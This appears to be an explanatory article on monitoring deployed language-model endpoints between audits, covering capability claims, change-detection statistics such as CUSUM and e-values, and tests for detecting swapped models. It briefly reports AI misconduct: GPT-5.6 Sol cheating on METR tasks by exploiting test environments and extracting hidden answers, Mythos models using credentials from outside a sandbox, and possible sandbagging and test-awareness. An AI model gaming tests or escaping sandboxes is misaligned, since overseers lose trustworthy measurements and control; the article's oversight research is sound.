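# Continuous behavioural monitoring of AI systems between periodic audits

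## What does a reported capability claim, and what does an audit establish about it?

Continuous behavioural monitoring of an AI system means sampling its outputs at short intervals and comparing them with an earlier record, called the baseline. An automated procedure, the monitor, sends test inputs called probes and raises an alarm when a statistical rule finds a departure from the baseline. Most of the systems concerned are large language models, which generate text one word or piece of a word at a time. Most users don't have a copy of the model and instead send requests to an endpoint, the address through which a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI serves a particular model. The provider can change what runs behind that address at any time.

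An audit examines an AI system more deeply than monitoring does, but it lasts only some weeks, and the system keeps changing after the auditor reports a conclusion. Financial reporting has used a similar arrangement for more than thirty years, with automated checks of transactions between periodic audits of the accounts. How much a monitor can add to an AI audit depends on what the auditor established, which depends in turn on what the developer claimed.

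### Floor, ceiling and identity claims

A reported capability is a statement, usually by the developer, of what an AI system can or cannot do. Many such statements appear in system cards, the documents of test results and safety arguments that developers publish with a new model. These statements differ in logical form, and therefore in what evidence would settle them.

A floor claim puts a system's performance at or above a stated level. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported that the model had rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anyone with the model and the list of vulnerabilities could run the test again. (There is still room to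 argue about what a pass means. A model that remembered a published account of a bug would score the same as one that worked it out.)

A ceiling claim is a claim that a model performs at or below some level, or lacks an ability altogether. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic stated that the model does not cross the capability threshold for automated AI research and development, and that it is "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks from its models. In the same card, Anthropic treated Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (a level it labels CB-1) but not with novel ones (CB-2).

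An identity claim is a claim that the system answering requests today is the one the auditor examined. *Model IDs and versioning*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for programmers, provides partial support for such a claim. Each model ID, such as claude-opus-5, refers to a single fixed snapshot. Anthropic promises not to update the weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training) or the configuration of an existing ID, and ships any update under a new one. The promise does not cover the short aliases for some older models, which point to the most recent snapshot. It also does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, or the sampling logic that picks each next word. Anthropic warns that changes to these surrounding components occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. A user who relies on the ID therefore knows that the weights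 are the same, but not that the whole system is.

A chatbot's statements about its own abilities are also capability claims. One that answers "I can't read that file format" makes a ceiling claim, and one that promises a correct proof makes a floor claim. Neither statement has special authority, and an examiner can test it like a sentence in a system card, by setting the task and comparing the result. A model can judge its own work poorly even when it has the underlying skill. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage on biology trials in which Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 highly capable at supporting literature review and computational analysis, but prone to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work.

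### Behaviour and capability

Behaviour is what a system does under given conditions. Capability is what it could do with the best elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools or further training to bring out the system's highest performance. Testers can observe only behaviour and have to infer capability from it.

Let *S*(*c*) be the score that a model gets under conditions *c*, which include the prompt, the tools, the amount of text the model may generate while working, and any extra training. The model's capability is the maximum of *S*(*c*) over all the conditions that somebody could realistically arrange. A floor claim at level *L* requires only one such *c* for which *S*(*c*) ≥ *L*, so a clean success, repeated often enough to rule out luck, establishes it. A ceiling claim at level *U* requires *S*(*c*) ≤ *U* for every such *c*, but a tester tries only a few. A low score may mean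 that the model cannot do the task, that nobody found the right prompt, or that the model underperformed on purpose (sandbagging).

Anthropic's products show how far a system's behaviour can differ from the underlying model's capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model. Fable, for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The 5.2 versions are set up the same way. Help Net Security reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers if the request concerns cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers if it concerns biology. A tester who asked Fable 5.2 to write an exploit would therefore probably be grading Opus 4.8. The score would be a fair description of the endpoint's behaviour but almost worthless as evidence about Fable's own weights.

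A behaviour can also become less frequent while capability grows. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Yet Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. The model probably became less inclined to escape rather than less able. However, suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in the 5.2 models' outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, which makes the low figure a less reliable guide to ordinary use.

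Nobody can test a model under every condition, so developers support ceiling claims with argument and expensive trials. For the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic had expert teams work on research problems with Mythos 5.2. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, although 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model stays below the threshold but complains that the company has not made clear what higher number would have crossed it. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the same determination for Mythos 5.1, points out that the determination depends on human-intensive evaluations. This dependence matters for monitoring because nobody can repeat a trial with 16 specialists every night.

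### What an audit is

An audit of an AI system is an independent, time-limited examination of a claim against stated criteria. This definition follows general auditing practice, in which an independent party examines something against existing standards and gives an opinion. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces the modern practice to Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which required directors to give investors audited financial statements, and the core of the practice has stayed much the same since.

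The meaning of "audit" also varies in other ways. Mökander separates technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's properties and capabilities, from process-oriented audits, which examine the developer's governance and quality management. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from accounting. It reserves "audit" for the examination of outcomes, mostly after deployment, and uses "assurance" for an examination that also covers processes and continues throughout a system's life. A behavioural monitor extends the technology-oriented audit. It collects outputs, which reveal very little about how a company makes its safety decisions.

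In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors with access to non-public information to verify developers' specific claims and evaluate their systems and practices. They grade the resulting confidence using four AI Assurance Levels. They warn that a conclusion that was accurate at the time of the assessment may mislead in some respects "within days or weeks", so they propose that every finding state the assumptions it depends on and expire when a key assumption fails.

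For a finding about capability, those assumptions include the model version, its configuration, the test set-up and the scoring rule. The version tested can differ from the one released. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced models, examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, as thezvi reports. This mismatch matters little for a ceiling claim, since a limit on the stronger version should also apply to the weaker one. It would be a defect in a floor claim, and the early version would provide a poor baseline for the released one. METR's (2026) external review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report addressed an argument about the risk from "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model". The findings of such a review do not automatically apply to a stronger successor.

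Successor models arrive quickly. METR later spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal AI research and published its report on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic finished training three new internal models between July and October.

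Whether a capability threshold has been met can depend on how the threshold is defined. In its card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic placed the model below the AI research threshold on the ground that its use inside the company did not double the pace of progress. thezvi objects that the relevant point estimate was 1.88, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28, so nobody could rule out a doubling. A day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the filing for a stock-market listing, and acknowledged that it had met the threshold. The policy applies where the company will "observe or expect" the stated acceleration, and Anthropic now expected it from future models. The card's claim and the admission can both be true, because the claim concerns the present model and the admission concerns the general rate of progress.

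### One model, three time horizons

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a reported capability can depend on the scoring rule alone. METR expresses ability at software work as a 50% time horizon, which is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR estimates the time horizon from how consistently the model finishes each task.

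METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Cheating means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. For example, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to one task to reveal a hidden set of tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to count such runs.

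| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although every row uses the same model and the same recorded attempts. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which limit how high the estimate can go. With almost nothing else to limit it, the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. If the cheating attempts count as successes, the estimate is far above the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

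METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based that conclusion on evidence from outside the test, namely other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities.

Which number to use depends on the claim. For a floor claim about honest software work, 11.3 hours is sensible, though a cautious reader would use the 5 hours at the bottom of the interval. For a ceiling claim, the same scoring is risky, because a model that took a shortcut might have managed the task without it, and finding the shortcut also took some skill. METR also says that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A tester could therefore change the score by rewording an instruction, even if the model stayed the same.

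METR's independence was also limited. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

### How a claim goes wrong between audits

Suppose an auditor confirmed a claim in March, but by September the claim is wrong. This could have happened in three ways, and a monitor's role is very different in each.

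The system may have changed, for example because the provider replaced the weights behind the endpoint, adjusted a safety classifier or altered the sampling. Monitors are best suited to this case because they repeat the same probes, compare the answers with those of the audited system, and raise an alarm when the difference is large enough. The alarm casts doubt on the identity claim. It doesn't establish whether a floor or ceiling claim still holds, since a system can answer differently without having become more or less capable.

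A system can also stay the same while its tools or uses change. Brundage and colleagues mention that models are being built into increasingly autonomous software and that user behaviour shifts. Access can widen too. Help Net Security notes that organisations normally apply to a verification programme for Mythos, but Claude Enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a code-scanning product. A risk assessment that had assumed only verified users would then need review, even if the model's weights had not changed. Probes to the bare endpoint would return the same answers as in March. To detect the change, a monitor would have to sample the model inside its new tools or use real traffic, and outsiders usually have access to neither.

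The claim may also have been false already in March, which need not involve deceit. Anthropic lowered a published score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, from 82.62% to 82.07% after an improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions; on a rerun with the leaks removed, 5 of the 11 answers were still correct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 at first gave a limit of one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for a test that had an unlimited token budget. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 at first gave "max" as the effort setting at which the model did best on a benchmark, which the company had to correct to "high". These errors were small, but a ceiling claim that rests on weak elicitation could be wrong by far more, and a monitor would not reveal the error. The monitor's baseline comes from the same system that the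 auditor misjudged, so new probes will match it as long as nothing changes. To find the error, someone has to re-examine the claim itself, with stronger elicitation or a different scoring rule.

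## How does a statistical monitor decide that something has changed?

A language model's answers vary from one request to the next even when nobody has altered the model, because most endpoints pick each word partly at random. A monitor that raised an alarm at every departure from the baseline would raise alarms constantly, so it needs a rule for how large a departure has to be. That rule has to remain reliable when applied every few hours for years.

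### Comparing new answers with old ones

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a working example called Stability Monitor. The operator chooses a fixed set of prompts as probes and sends them to the endpoint repeatedly, 800 short requests in all. A second program converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts similar texts close together. The resulting collection is the baseline. Every few hours the monitor sends the same prompts again, computes a distance between the new collection and the baseline, and updates a running measure of the evidence for a change. When that measure passes a preset threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. (Other monitors compare log probabilities instead of sampled text, but the steps are the same.)

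Leshin and colleagues use the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between an old answer and a new one, minus both the average distance between two old answers and the average distance between two new ones. If old and new answers come from the same distribution, the result is zero apart from sampling noise.

A two-sample test estimates how much two samples would differ by chance if both came from the same distribution, which is the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability, if that hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. An operator who raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05 has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test.

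Suppose an endpoint passed 60 of 100 probes at the audit and 75 of 100 today. A permutation test pools the 200 results, splits them at random into two groups of 100 and records the gap between the groups' pass counts, repeating this at least a thousand times. If nothing has changed, the labels "audit" and "today" are arbitrary, and the real gap should look like a typical shuffled one. Here only about 2% of shuffles put the second group 15 or more passes ahead, so the p-value is about 0.02. The same procedure works with the energy distance or almost any other measure, without a formula for how the measure is distributed when nothing has changed.

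Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that tests of this kind should be routine in medicine. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after deployment. The paper reports no experiments and doesn't cover large language models, but it shows how to frame monitoring as separate hypothesis tests with known error rates. One test checks whether the data have changed at all. Another checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ, which the user sets at the smallest clinically important drop. A tolerance is useful well beyond medicine, because with enough probes even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The performance test needs correct answers to score against,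 and in hospitals these often arrive late or not at all.

Probes with a known answer or an automatic score avoid most of that difficulty. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) reports detecting changes in toxicity and translation performance with hundreds of prompts and only ordinary access to the model's interface.

### Why an ordinary test fails when repeated

The 5% error rate applies to one test. An hourly monitor runs 8,760 tests a year, so it will raise about 8,760 × 0.05 = 438 false alarms on one endpoint that never changes. If the tests are independent, the chance of a day with no false alarms is 0.95^24, or 29%.

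Retesting all the accumulated data after every new answer also fails. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value this way is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms in a set-up that many companies use, where one language model grades the output of another. The grader can itself change without notice, so Li had it re-score a fixed set of items that humans had already labelled, and tracked the gap between its scores and the human labels. A standard z-test, repeated on a rolling window after every observation at the 5% level, raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on another. When Li introduced a change, the test raised an alarm before the change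 occurred in 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset and 10 of 60 on the second.

Batch size also affects how often false alarms occur. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) compares several detectors over 30 days of data with no drift. With batches of fewer than 200 samples, one common measure, PSI, triggered alarms nearly every day. The paper also tests the usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. All three detectors that received the correction raised substantially fewer false alarms, but they also became less sensitive to real drift.

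For a year of hourly tests, the Bonferroni correction would set the cut-off at 0.05/8,760, or about 0.0000057. A permutation test would need roughly 175,000 shuffles to produce a p-value that small. A modest but constant change might never produce a p-value below the cut-off in any single hour, even though a month of results taken together would be strong evidence of it.

### CUSUM

Factories met this problem long before AI. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace the field to industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, when Walter Shewhart proposed an alarm whenever a single measurement fell outside set limits. His rule ignores earlier measurements, so it can be very slow to detect a small change. E. S. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, published in 1954, adds the evidence up:

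*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t*−1) + log[*p*₁(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*)]), with an alarm when *S*(*t*) ≥ *h*.

Here *S*(*t*) is the running sum after probe *t*, *x* is the result of that probe, *p*₀(*x*) is the probability of that result under the baseline, and *p*₁(*x*) is its probability after the change the monitor is meant to detect. The sum rises when a result is more probable after the change than under the baseline and falls when it is less probable, but never below zero. The threshold *h* sets how much evidence the monitor needs to signal a change.

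Suppose an endpoint passed 60% of probes at the audit and the monitor looks for a rise to 70%. Each pass adds log(0.70/0.60) = 0.154 to the sum, and each fail subtracts 0.288. While the pass rate stays at 0.60, the sum loses 0.023 per probe on average and keeps returning to zero. If the rate rises to 0.70, the sum gains 0.0216 per probe on average. This gain is the average evidence for the change that one probe supplies. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one, measured in nats.

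For independent probes, the mean time to a false alarm is at least e^*h* probes, and the detection delay is roughly *h* divided by the divergence. With *h* = ln 10,000 = 9.21, false alarms come on average at most once in 10,000 probes, or once in 500 days at 20 probes a day. At a divergence of 0.0216 nats per probe, the delay is about 9.21/0.0216 = 426 probes, or 21 days. A jump from 0.60 to 0.90 has a divergence of 0.226 nats per probe, so a monitor built for that change detects it in about 41 probes, or two days.

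| Threshold *h* | Mean time to a false alarm, at least | Delay, 0.60 to 0.70 | Delay, 0.60 to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln 1,000 = 6.91 | 50 days | 16 days | 1.5 days |
| ln 10,000 = 9.21 | 500 days | 21 days | 2 days |
| ln 100,000 = 11.51 | 5,000 days | 27 days | 2.5 days |

The time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it (*Sequential change-point detection*, 2022). Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds five days to the delay for the small change and half a day for the large one. The size of the change affects the delay far more than the threshold does, but the operator cannot control it. More probes per day would shorten the delay but cost more to run.

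Under these assumptions, no method can do much better than CUSUM. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proof that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest possible for a given mean time between false alarms, as that time becomes long. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, report that later researchers proved a slightly modified version exactly optimal. They illustrate the trade-off between delay and false alarms with a simulated stream whose mean shifts at observation 500 by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift after 60 observations, a shorter delay than average. With a threshold of 1, it raised a false alarm at observation 112.

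The e^*h* bound is very cautious for small changes. In the 0.60 to 0.70 example, a standard approximation puts the true mean time to a false alarm at several hundred thousand probes when *h* is 9.21. An operator who accepts one false alarm in 10,000 probes could use a threshold nearer 5 and cut the delay to about ten days. Halme and Koivunen recommend finding such a threshold by simulation. But the lower threshold depends more heavily on the baseline model being right, so the cautious bound has some use as a safety margin.

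CUSUM also requires the operator to specify in advance the size and direction of the change to detect. If the monitor is tuned to detect a rise to 0.70 and the pass rate jumps to 0.90, the alarm comes after about 84 probes, compared with 41 for a monitor tuned to 0.90. If the rate rises only to 0.65, the sum has almost no upward drift, and an alarm depends largely on chance. A fall to 0.50 pushes the sum towards zero, so detecting falls requires a second CUSUM running alongside the first.

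### E-values and looking at any time

E-values express evidence as winnings from a bet, so the stakes can be set as the data arrive. For example, a bettor might start with £1 and bet on every probe that the endpoint's pass rate has risen from 0.60 to 0.70. A pass multiplies the money by 0.70/0.60 = 1.167 and a fail multiplies it by 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. If the true rate is still 0.60, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 1.167 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1, so the bettor can't expect a profit. If the rate is 0.70, the money tends to grow by about 2% a probe.

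An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The bettor's running total is an e-process, which means its expected value under the null is at most 1 whenever the bettor decides to stop. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that such a process ever reaches 1/α is at most α if the null is true. Suppose the bettor plans to quit on reaching £20 and has probability *q* of getting there. This plan leaves the bettor with at least £20*q* on average, but no plan can leave the bettor with more than £1 on average, so *q* is at most 1/20.

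The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays at or below 5% over the monitor's whole life, even if an operator who raises an alarm at £20 checks the total after every probe, stops early, or continues for another year because the total looks promising. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. The bettor doesn't need to know the new pass rate and can base each bet on earlier results, as long as the bet is placed before the next result comes in.

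Li compared an e-process with other methods on the same stream of re-scored items. The e-process raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged runs. When Li replaced the grading model with a newer, slightly more lenient one, average scores moved by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The e-process detected the replacement in 97% of runs on the first dataset and 83% on the second. Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, also kept false alarms low once Li had calibrated it on 60 unchanged streams, but it detected the replacement in only 8% of runs on the first dataset and 40% on the second. However, the e-process had a median delay of 498 items on the first dataset, or about 100 re-scored items, since only every fifth item triggered a re-scoring.

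Leshin and colleagues use e-values to combine the p-values from successive comparisons with the baseline. In one trial they lowered the endpoint's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, from 0.7 to 0.6. The monitor raised an alarm at the 18th hourly comparison, after 14,400 requests. Accumulating evidence across comparisons thus revealed a change that no ordinary user would have noticed in a handful of answers.

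Leshin and colleagues' design has a weak point because every comparison uses the same baseline sample. If that sample is unusual, all later comparisons will be slightly off and the errors will add up. Ville's inequality requires each bet to be fair given everything that came before, and the shared baseline may break that condition. Leshin and colleagues do not specify how they combine the p-values, so it is hard to tell how much of the inequality's protection is left. Li avoids most of the problem by having the original grader score every item in the fixed set before monitoring starts, so the baseline is an exact average over that set rather than an estimate from a sample.

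Zhou and colleagues apply e-values to audits in which the auditor picks each test case after seeing the earlier results and stops when satisfied. Standard statistical tests aren't valid under these conditions, although practitioners often work this way with 10 to 50 cases. The procedure tests whether every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of inputs scores at or above a required level. This is a floor claim about each subgroup, so it goes further than checking for change.

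The first experiment used a simulated system with a hidden weakness in chemistry questions and ran each method 100 times. Adaptive auditors found the weakness much more often than auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 observations. The second experiment tested a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its overall agreement with human readers was 88%, above the required 83%, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and needed fewer notes than auditors with fixed plans to show that the system fell short.

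Certifying a pass takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid procedure can certify one before a preset testing budget runs out, except with a probability no higher than its error rate. Their weaker auditors also often passed flawed systems. The same caution applies to a monitor that raises no alarm, since the lack of an alarm is only informative if the probes would have detected the change.

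### Any false alarm, or one every so often

CUSUM's running sum is the logarithm of the bettor's money in the e-process example, except that CUSUM tops the money up to £1 whenever it falls below. With unlimited top-ups, the bettor will eventually reach any target, so CUSUM is certain to raise a false alarm at some point, and e^*h* only limits how often this happens. The e-process gets no top-ups and has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

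The stronger guarantee makes detection slower. If the pass rate stays at 0.60 for 1,000 probes, or 50 days, and then rises to 0.70, the bettor who kept making the same bets has lost nearly everything by the time of the change. Reaching £20 then takes roughly 1,180 more probes, or 59 days, compared with 21 days for CUSUM with *h* = 9.21. Bettors can lose less by betting little while the evidence is weak, or by spreading the £1 over many possible starting dates, as Zhou and colleagues do in two of their procedures, but some extra delay usually remains. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that methods which limit the chance of any false alarm often have longer delays than methods which limit how often false alarms occur.

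A long mean time between false alarms can also be misleading. If an operator tunes a monitor to a mean of 500 days, and false alarms are equally likely at any time, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 52%. That is acceptable if an alarm only triggers a larger batch of probes, but too high if an alarm would be grounds for publicly accusing a provider of swapping its model. The e-process is better for that purpose, even though it takes longer to detect a change.

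E-values can be used with top-ups too. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) uses e-values to build CUSUM-style rules that guarantee a minimum average time between false alarms. The operator does not need to know the exact distribution of results before or after the change.

*What Changed?* (2026) explains that its anytime guarantee covers one monitoring period, which ends with an alarm and a new reference sample. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so to limit false alarms over the monitor's whole life, the operator has to divide the permitted error among the periods, for example 2.5% for the first and 1.25% for the next.

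### Correlated probes and unsteady servers

Neither e^*h* nor Ville's inequality holds if the operator treats correlated probes as independent. Suppose an endpoint's servers handle probes in groups of five, and all five pass or fail together. A passing group multiplies the bettor's money by 1.167^5 = 2.16 and a failing group by 0.75^5 = 0.24. At an unchanged pass rate of 0.60, the average multiplier is 1.39 instead of 1. The bettor's money therefore grows on average even though nothing has changed, and false alarms can become far more frequent than the formula allows. The operator could count each group as a single result, but 20 probes a day would then provide only four results, and the 21-day delay would grow to about 107 days. Real correlations are probably weaker, but an operator would have to measure them to know.

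The permutation test has a similar weakness, as Dolin and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that the samples within each period are independent and come from the same distribution. If answers from the same hour resemble each other more than answers from different hours, shuffling them together makes an ordinary difference between two hours look unusual.

There are good reasons to expect such patterns in served models. Leshin and colleagues list differences in hardware, caching and the software that runs the model, and note that the number of requests a server processes together can affect the output. These effects remain even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely next word. In November 2025, almost every fingerprint they took of the model Kimi-K2 at one provider, DeepInfra, set off an alarm. Each alarm may have correctly detected a change in the distribution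 of answers, but an alarm that sounds nearly every time can't show whether somebody has also replaced the weights.

A baseline that covers several days and different levels of traffic would include more of this ordinary variation. The operator could also use Dolin and colleagues' tolerance and raise an alarm only when the difference exceeds the endpoint's usual fluctuations. Both measures make small changes harder to detect. The operator may also need to recalibrate thresholds for every model. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a detector with thresholds calibrated on GPT-4o-mini did not transfer to other models.

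### Many endpoints at once

An operator who watches 200 endpoints, each averaging 500 days between false alarms, will see a false alarm about every two and a half days. Companies that continuously check their own financial transactions have struggled with too many alarms for the same reason. To reduce this to one false alarm per 500 days across all 200 endpoints, the operator can add ln 200 = 5.3 to the CUSUM threshold. The delay in detecting a change from 0.60 to 0.70 then increases from 21 days to about 34.

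A less strict option is to limit the false discovery proportion, the share of declared changes that are false. An operator who can investigate ten alarms a week may not mind if one of them is false. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) develops methods for this that allow the streams to depend on one another. It warns that a guarantee derived for one stream need not hold once the decision to stop also depends on other streams. This could easily happen, for example, if an alarm on one endpoint prompts the operator to look more closely at its neighbours.

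Averaging all results into one stream avoids the multiple tests but can hide a local problem. Li created a mild drop in quality confined to one topic and one scoring criterion. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop at any of three sampling rates, while separate e-processes for each topic detected it at all three.

### Slow drift and the moving baseline

Some operators update the baseline regularly so that harmless changes don't keep setting off alarms, but slow drift then becomes part of the baseline. Suppose an endpoint's pass rate falls by one percentage point a month, from 0.60 to 0.48 over a year, and the monitor compares each month with the one before. The first month's 600 probes supply only about 0.12 nats of evidence for the one-point fall, against a threshold of 9.21, and later months supply about the same. The monitor will most likely raise no alarm all year,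 although the pass rate has fallen by a fifth.

If the audit's baseline were still in place, the difference at the end of the year would be 12 points. Each probe would then provide 0.029 nats of information, and a monitor looking for a fall of that size would need about 16 days, even if it started from zero. Dolin and colleagues still consider gradual decline an open problem, especially in small groups of patients, where data are scarce.

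Stability Monitor keeps its baseline fixed until an alarm, so that the baseline does not absorb slow drift, and then adopts the latest fingerprint as the new baseline. After the first alarm, it is therefore comparing the endpoint with a version that no auditor has examined, and the absence of further alarms is evidence only that nothing has changed since the last one. An operator who wants to keep checking whether the endpoint is still the audited version has to keep the audit's baseline as well and run a second comparison against it.

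A fixed baseline doesn't help if the drift started before the baseline was recorded. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* studies how models' performance declines as a conversation gets longer. The decline began with the first turn, so the baseline period already included it. With thresholds set for a 5% chance of a false alarm, the best detector in one part of the study caught 6.7% of the changes.

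## How well do monitors detect a change of model behind an interface?

Researchers can measure how often a monitor misses real changes only if they know when the changes happened. They therefore alter open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines and count how many alterations a test detects. On commercial endpoints, they can count alarms but can seldom check whether the model really changed.

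### Comparing whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether two endpoints produce the same distribution of text. The tester sends an endpoint 25 prompts, each a 100-character fragment of Wikipedia, and collects about ten continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long. The tester also sends the same prompts to a reference copy of the model. The test then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two reference answers agree at 6 positions on average, two endpoint answers also agree at 6, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer agree at only 4. The test statistic is then 6 + 6 − 2 × 4 = 4. It stays near zero when the models match.

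In simulations with a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected the change in about three trials out of four. The changes were watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in word choice) and quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save money). The test was much weaker against the mildest quantization, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected fine-tuning, or further training, in more than half of trials after only 42 training steps. This worked even when the training examples were computer code and the probes were Wikipedia fragments. Training on one subject evidently affects answers on others, so a handful of unrelated prompts can serve as probes.

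In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint passed if its answers matched those from Meta's published weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Eleven failed, including every Perplexity endpoint. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Its answers also varied less than the reference's, so a changed sampling setting could explain the result as well as changed weights could. Together AI's endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI and that no provider received the results before publication.

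Auditing one endpoint cost at most $0.93, but the test needs a trusted reference. For a closed model such as Claude, an outsider can only compare the endpoint's answers with its earlier ones or with those from another endpoint that serves the same model.

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compared text more crudely in *You've Changed*. They scored generated reviews, news stories and tweets for features such as sentiment and range of vocabulary, then tested whether two models' scores had the same distribution. The test distinguished between older OpenAI models, but it used 2,000 generated reviews per model.

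### One token and its log probabilities

A model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before choosing one, so the chosen token alone reveals little of what the model computed. Some endpoints also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities returned.

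Server load and hardware make these numbers fluctuate too, so the monitor repeats the request and averages each token's log probability, once for the baseline period and once for the new one. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *n* is the number of different tokens that appeared in either period, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the baseline and new periods. If a token is missing from a response, the monitor uses the lowest log probability in that response, since the true value can't be higher. A permutation test then turns *S* into a p-value.

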